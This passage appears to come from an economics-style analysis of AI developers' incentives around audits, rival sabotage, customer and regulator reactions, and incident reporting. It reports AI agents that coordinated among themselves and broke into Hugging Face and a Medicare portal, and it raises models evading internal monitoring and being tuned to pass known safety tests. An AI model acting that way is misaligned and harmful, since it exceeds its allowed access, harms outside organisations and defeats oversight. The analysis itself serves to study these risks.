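Honest disagreement explains the facts about as well as rivalry does. Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses, though a third party could correct for differences in tokenization by measuring loss per character on the same text. Kaplan gave competitors information about Anthropic and evidence of flaws in its training, though he didn't need to do either to block the proposal. Larsen and colleagues, who work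 for neither company, agree with him that perplexity can be gamed, but they still support the limit because the industry could improve an imperfect standard later.

The main question is how much a limit would achieve if developers could still improve their models under it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that publicly downloadable models whose perplexity stayed the same improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It would slow progress less if developers moved their best researchers to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks that AI's share of research work and the quality of monitoring deserve as much attention as any measure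 of performance.

Each company could show good faith by accepting a limit that removed its own advantage. OpenAI could accept one that also covered reinforcement learning and was measured by an outsider. Anthropic could accept a limit on loss as one part of a wider scheme, which Kaplan did not rule out in his reply. If either company kept finding new defects after the other had fixed the old ones, competitive positioning would become the more likely explanation.

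An agreement would also carry legal risk. According to Infobae, Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis supported him that day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing to hold back their products. A developer could now cite competition law as a reason to reject a common limit, whether or not it was sincerely worried about breaking that law.

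### Has anyone sabotaged a rival's evaluation?

Nobody appears to have shown that a developer sabotaged a test of a competitor's model. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a competent saboteur would leave no trace, and evaluators' reports describe limits set by the company under review, not interference by others.

In the documented cases, developers mostly limited scrutiny of themselves by publishing late, interpreting their own frameworks loosely or controlling what assessors could say. That fits the race model of Choi and colleagues, in which a developer gains more by faking its own result than by wrecking the oversight regime. OpenAI aimed its subpoenas at critics, and the public criticism of xAI came from competitors who wanted it to report more.

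Developers could more easily interfere with each other's assessments if they shared an assessor. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Either company could claim that METR's staff had leaked its secrets to the other, and even a false accusation might end both assessments. Such a claim would be easier to refute if METR kept separate teams at the two companies.

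## How customers and regulators responded to safety failures

A developer considering wrecking an audit has to guess what will happen to its own sales if oversight visibly fails. In the inequality for rival developers, that guess is r, the share of total demand that disappears, which the earlier example assumed to be 15%. Economists have measured something similar in other industries by tracking competitors' sales after one firm's failure became public. The AI industry has had its own cases since July 2026, but the data on them are much rougher.

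### What rivals lost after scandals in cars and toys

In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. A developer that tuned a model to pass a known safety test would be doing much the same. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) examines how the scandal affected other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz.

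They partly relied on difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group's sales from the change in the studied group's sales over the same period to remove general market trends. They also estimated demand to put a dollar value on how much buyers want each car. After the scandal, buyers valued the other German makers' vehicles $2,057 less on average, and those makers' annual sales fell by 34.6%.

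With a loss of that size, the developer in the earlier example would lose 13.8 (0.346 × 40) if oversight failed, which is more than its gain of 13, so it would not obstruct the audit even if nobody could catch it. But the buyers in this case grouped companies by nationality, and some who gave up on German cars presumably bought Japanese or American ones, so a rival outside the suspected group may gain from a scandal. Such switching can also make a simple comparison between groups overstate the loss, because the comparison group picks up the customers that the other group loses.

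The toy industry is a closer match for an industry in which buyers can hardly tell which companies are safer. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before, mostly because toys made in China contained lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, examined monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. At Christmas 2007, the types of toy that a manufacturer had recalled sold about 30% less. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing also sold about 25% less than in 2005.

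These losses come almost entirely from what buyers inferred about other toys, since 78% of the recalled toys were no longer on sale when the recall came. The economy does not seem to explain the losses, because video game sales rose by about 43% in the same year and book sales were flat. But the estimate depends on one bad Christmas in a business driven by fashion, and Freedman and colleagues concede that no single comparison year is clearly the right one. The journal version of *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2012) counts 212 recalls instead of 276 and also finds large losses across the industry.

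Manufacturers that had recalled one type of toy did better on their other types than companies with no recalls. Parents may not have known which brands belonged to which company, or the big manufacturers may have spent heavily to repair their reputations. Either way, large firms with many products got through their own recalls fairly well, while competitors with no recalls suffered.

Not every failure spreads like this. Freedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a car recall reduced demand for similar-sized cars from other makers, but also a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman that found airline crashes had little or no effect on demand. The measured values of r therefore run from about zero to a third. The damage from lead paint may have spread because the fault lay in a practice common across the toy industry. AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so customers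 would have some reason to think that other companies' models had the same fault.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police one another. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, described INPO at length as a possible model for the oil industry.

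At that time INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months. A team of about 20 people studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant and then wrote a report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and a third were on long-term loan from the industry. The rest were staff from other plants who joined for one inspection and could not come from the company under review.

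INPO kept the results from the public but shared them with competitors. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums and charged better sites less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equivalent level of oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed ending the company's cover. No company ever left. Operators also bear part of one another's accident costs because the US government phased out its own indemnity for them in favour of more risk-sharing within the industry, as *When Does Regulation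 by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts. Frontier developers appear to have no comparable arrangement.

INPO showed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that it would act against a member. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

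According to the National Commission, the industry cut workers' collective radiation exposure to a sixth of its 1980s level and greatly reduced emergency reactor shutdowns. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the federal regulator was inspecting the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Rees gives a more favourable account of the industry's self-regulation in *Hostages of Each Other*.

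Companies that share a reputation may still resist oversight. Offshore oil drillers also depended on one another's safety, but for years their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, resisted a federal rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. It also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped regulators identify risks. The government adopted the management rule only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers, almost two decades after Britain took the same approach. The Institute also wrote the industry's safety standards, which industry representatives told the commission had sunk to a level almost every operator could meet.

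Both the nuclear and oil industries stood to lose from one member's accident, so that risk doesn't explain the difference between them. Nuclear operators had just had an accident, their insurer could withdraw cover, and their regulator could close a plant. The Petroleum Institute was primarily a lobbying organisation, and before 2010 its members could treat a blowout as a remote possibility. Frontier AI developers have had some accidents but no catastrophe, which puts them somewhere between the two industries.

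### App users and the Pentagon dispute

The first large reaction by AI customers in 2026 followed a dispute over safeguards rather than an accident. On 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on military use of its models. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, and the department accepted similar limits in it. Claude then replaced ChatGPT as the top U.S. app.

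*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily figures from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, ChatGPT's uninstalls in the United States were almost four times the previous day's, and its one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% on 28 February, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

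Far fewer people stopped using ChatGPT than these percentages suggest. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but weekday and weekend use may differ, and the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, also gained downloads faster than usual.

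Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had over 60% more free active users than at the start of the year, but that increase includes growth from before the dispute. A few days later Fortune reported that more than a million people a day were signing up, by Anthropic's count, while the company was losing big partnerships with defence contractors. The government and consumers reacted to the same decision in opposite ways. OpenAI's contract had similar limits, so many of those who switched were probably responding more to Anthropic's refusal than to any difference in terms.

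### Business customers after the break-ins

Companies spend far more on AI than most individuals do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published financial figures, so analysts had to rely on other companies' spending data, Kitson noted in August (*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026). The main source is Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software and reports what share of its American business customers pay each AI company. Its data cover more than 70,000 companies but over-represent technology firms and leave out large enterprises that use other providers (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

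| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Events by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | None of those discussed here |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Pentagon dispute |
| July | Nearly 44% | Nearly 40% | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed break-ins |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Federal subpoenas became public |

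Anthropic was already growing before January, so its stand may not explain all of the roughly 15 points it gained between January and April. The January figure in Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) included a one-month gain of 2.8 points, and VentureBeat described a year-long surge. If the April changes in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) are percentage points, Anthropic was at about 30.6% in March and OpenAI at 35.2%. On that reading, Anthropic's growth sped up to about 5.5 points a month in February and March, when the dispute was in the news. OpenAI lost less than one point over those two months and nearly three in April. Purchasing departments may take a month or two to act on staff opinions, or the April loss may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

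The summer's disclosures are a better test of how customers and regulators respond, because they concerned real failures. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability found one another on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reconstructs the episode from OpenAI's account and an independent review. Anthropic then disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September, and Meta and Google confirmed others.

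Business customers did not leave. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points in September, and the share paying Anthropic rose by 0.25. The share paying any AI company rose from 55.3% to 55.9%. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the same data and describes the increase since 2022 as steady. If businesses had reacted as toy buyers did in 2007, the overall share would have fallen by a quarter, to about 41%.

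Revenue also grew. Anthropic's prospectus, as summarised by the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie*, shows sales of $16.96 billion from July to September, more than in the first half of the year. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the same quarter. Investors did not punish Anthropic either, and it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion ten weeks after its last disclosure of the summer. OpenAI was struggling to raise money at $1.25 trillion, but its loss of about $13.5 billion in the quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, was reason enough for investors to hesitate.

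The slowdown in token spending just after the disclosures does not appear to have been a delayed punishment by customers. Spending on tokens, by which developers bill heavy users, jumped by 42% in July and then grew by only 1.5% over August and September. But customers were using more tokens throughout, and Ramp's economists attribute the slowdown mainly to falling prices. Anthropic's token revenue on Ramp fell by 13% in September, but a few companies could have caused that drop on their own, since 1% of firms account for 80% of the spending on the two developers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending reached a new peak in October.

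Customers stayed even though they had alternatives. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the models minimal. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI vendor, and that 52% of the companies that used either developer used both. The table can therefore miss shifts in usage, because a company can move most of its work to a rival and still count as a customer.

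Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, did not mention safety when he explained the summer's changes in August. He said OpenAI was gaining because developers liked its GPT-5.6 Sol model, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and data-retention rules. Anthropic had told Fable users that it must keep their data for 30 days. If Kharazian is right, customers reacted more visibly to a compliance requirement than to AI agents breaking into other companies. Such requirements raise c, the cost of compliance in the inequality, which gives a developer more reason to obstruct.

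Companies may also have thought that the break-ins did not concern them. The AI usage that Ramp tracks falls as sharply at weekends as ordinary card spending, which suggests that employees still start and supervise most of the work. A firm that checks its coding assistant's work may see little resemblance between that assistant and a thousand unsupervised agents in a hacking test. The incidents may also have led companies to supervise agents more closely. Sunday's share of usage fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but the first disclosure came three weeks into the latter quarter, so these figures do not show how much of the fall happened before it.

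Comparable figures for Meta and Google would not settle much, because both earn most of their money from advertising. Customers who had lost faith in all the American companies could also turn to cheaper Chinese models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss to Chinese models before the first disclosure, so any later loss would stand out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares have risen since then, with no sign of such a loss.

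### What regulators did with the same information

Regulators responded more slowly than app users but did much more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

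Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and those of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. These suits concern harm to users, which is a separate failure from OpenAI's agents escaping from tests.

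In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| | Federal Trade Commission | State attorneys general | Australian government |
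|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | Harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children | A breach of its own data portal |
| Speed | Inquiry opened in the summer, subpoenas public by mid-October | Florida in June, eight more states in October | Told three months after the breach, planning a crackdown by November |
| Tool | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony | Lawsuits | Public criticism and planned measures |
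| Target | Anthropic and OpenAI by name, and people at other AI companies | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, then AI companies generally |

The FTC's approach comes closest to what the earlier argument about regulators predicts, since the agency responded to missing information by demanding more. A rival that hid evidence from an auditor could not count on withholding it under subpoena. But the FTC can usually punish a company only for misleading or unfair conduct towards consumers, and an agent that breaks into a third party's servers during a test has not obviously misled any consumer. The FTC could more easily challenge the company's public promises about safety.

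The inquiry can do harm before it reaches a conclusion. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. It is unclear whether the break-ins prompted the inquiry. It could have begun before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and the FTC's interest in privacy policies suggests a wider concern. The FTC also belongs to an administration that had been fighting Anthropic since February, so its eagerness may be partly political.

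### Why the audiences differed

Customers in 2026 mostly asked whether a product was useful, while regulators could single out a company and make it hand over records. Voters could not subpoena a developer or vote against one. In November they rejected data centres and told exit pollsters that AI would do more harm than good, which is a judgment on the industry as a whole. The industry's collective reputation may therefore matter more in elections than in the market.

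The evidence does not prove that customers are more forgiving. Some may never have heard of the break-ins. Others may have thought less of OpenAI but still trusted it to write software, or may have decided that every developer had the same problem, so switching would gain them nothing. These customers would all look the same in Ramp's data. Surveying the same buyers before and after a disclosure about how safe they thought each developer was could tell them apart, but no such survey seems to exist for these incidents.

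Some customers are also voters. A manager can pay for Claude at work and vote against a data centre near home without contradiction, because the two decisions have different consequences. The break-ins also mostly harmed outsiders rather than customers. Volkswagen's buyers and the parents of toddlers had reason to fear for their own cars and children, while a company that uses ChatGPT lost nothing when ChatGPT's agents attacked Hugging Face. That difference alone could explain why safety failures hurt the car and toy industries but not the AI industry.

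### What it costs to report your own incident

A developer that expects punishment for reporting an incident has a reason to resist reporting rules, and one that expects credit has a reason to support them. In theory a report can improve its reputation. Suppose customers think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful one has a serious incident in 30% of years and reports 80% of them, while a careless one has an incident in 60% of years and reports 20%. A report then comes from a careful developer two times out of three:

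(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.18 ≈ 0.67

If an outsider exposes an incident that the developer kept quiet about, and is equally likely to expose careful and careless developers, the estimated probability that the developer is careful falls from 0.5 to 0.11. But customers who notice only that an incident happened lower their estimate to 0.33 whether the developer or an outsider reported it, so the developer gains nothing with them by being honest.

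The contrast between OpenAI's two cases fits the first kind of audience. The company announced the Hugging Face attack within about two weeks, and its business share kept rising. It took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a prime minister condemned it. The comparison is weak, though, because a government whose health portal was breached would be angry however quickly it was told.

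The two companies the FTC subpoenaed by name, Anthropic and OpenAI, had each published unusually detailed accounts of what their models had done. This suggests a penalty for openness, but they are also the two leading sellers of AI models to businesses, so the FTC might have chosen them anyway. The proper comparison would be with companies that had incidents and kept them secret, but nobody can observe those companies.

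Companies have more reason to conceal an incident when discovery is unlikely. If a company would lose 3 units by reporting an incident and 10 by being found out, it gains by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 30%. That chance is fairly high for a break-in, which leaves traces on another organisation's computers, but lower when a model evades monitoring inside its own developer's network, because there is no outside victim to notice. The summer's disclosures all concerned intrusions into other organisations, so they are poor evidence that developers would voluntarily report purely internal incidents.

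Outside evaluators might uncover such incidents, but they depend on the developers too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published the week after the Hugging Face disclosure, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A developer's finances also matter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which firms with thin margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A developer struggling to raise funds also has more to lose from bad news than one with plenty of cash.

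The inequality for rivals leaves out the effect of a shared reputation. A developer that fears a collapse of trust in the whole industry has less reason to make an audit fail publicly and more reason to stop anyone, including its competitors, from reporting accidents, since every report may drive away its customers. The toy companies with clean records lost a quarter of their sales because of other companies' recalls. The Petroleum Institute's resistance to better incident reporting fits this incentive, although the Institute also wanted to avoid the cost of the paperwork.

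INPO shared the lessons of each inspection with every plant without naming the site, and it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems, but it did not make the information public. This makes honesty less damaging to operators, but it also leaves customers unable to tell a good operator from a bad one. Electricity customers lost little because they rarely choose their nuclear plant, whereas a hospital choosing between AI models could use the names. California's law takes a similar approach to INPO's. The state will begin publishing anonymised totals in 2027, which will let researchers count the incidents but not check whether the companies that reported the most lost business as a result.
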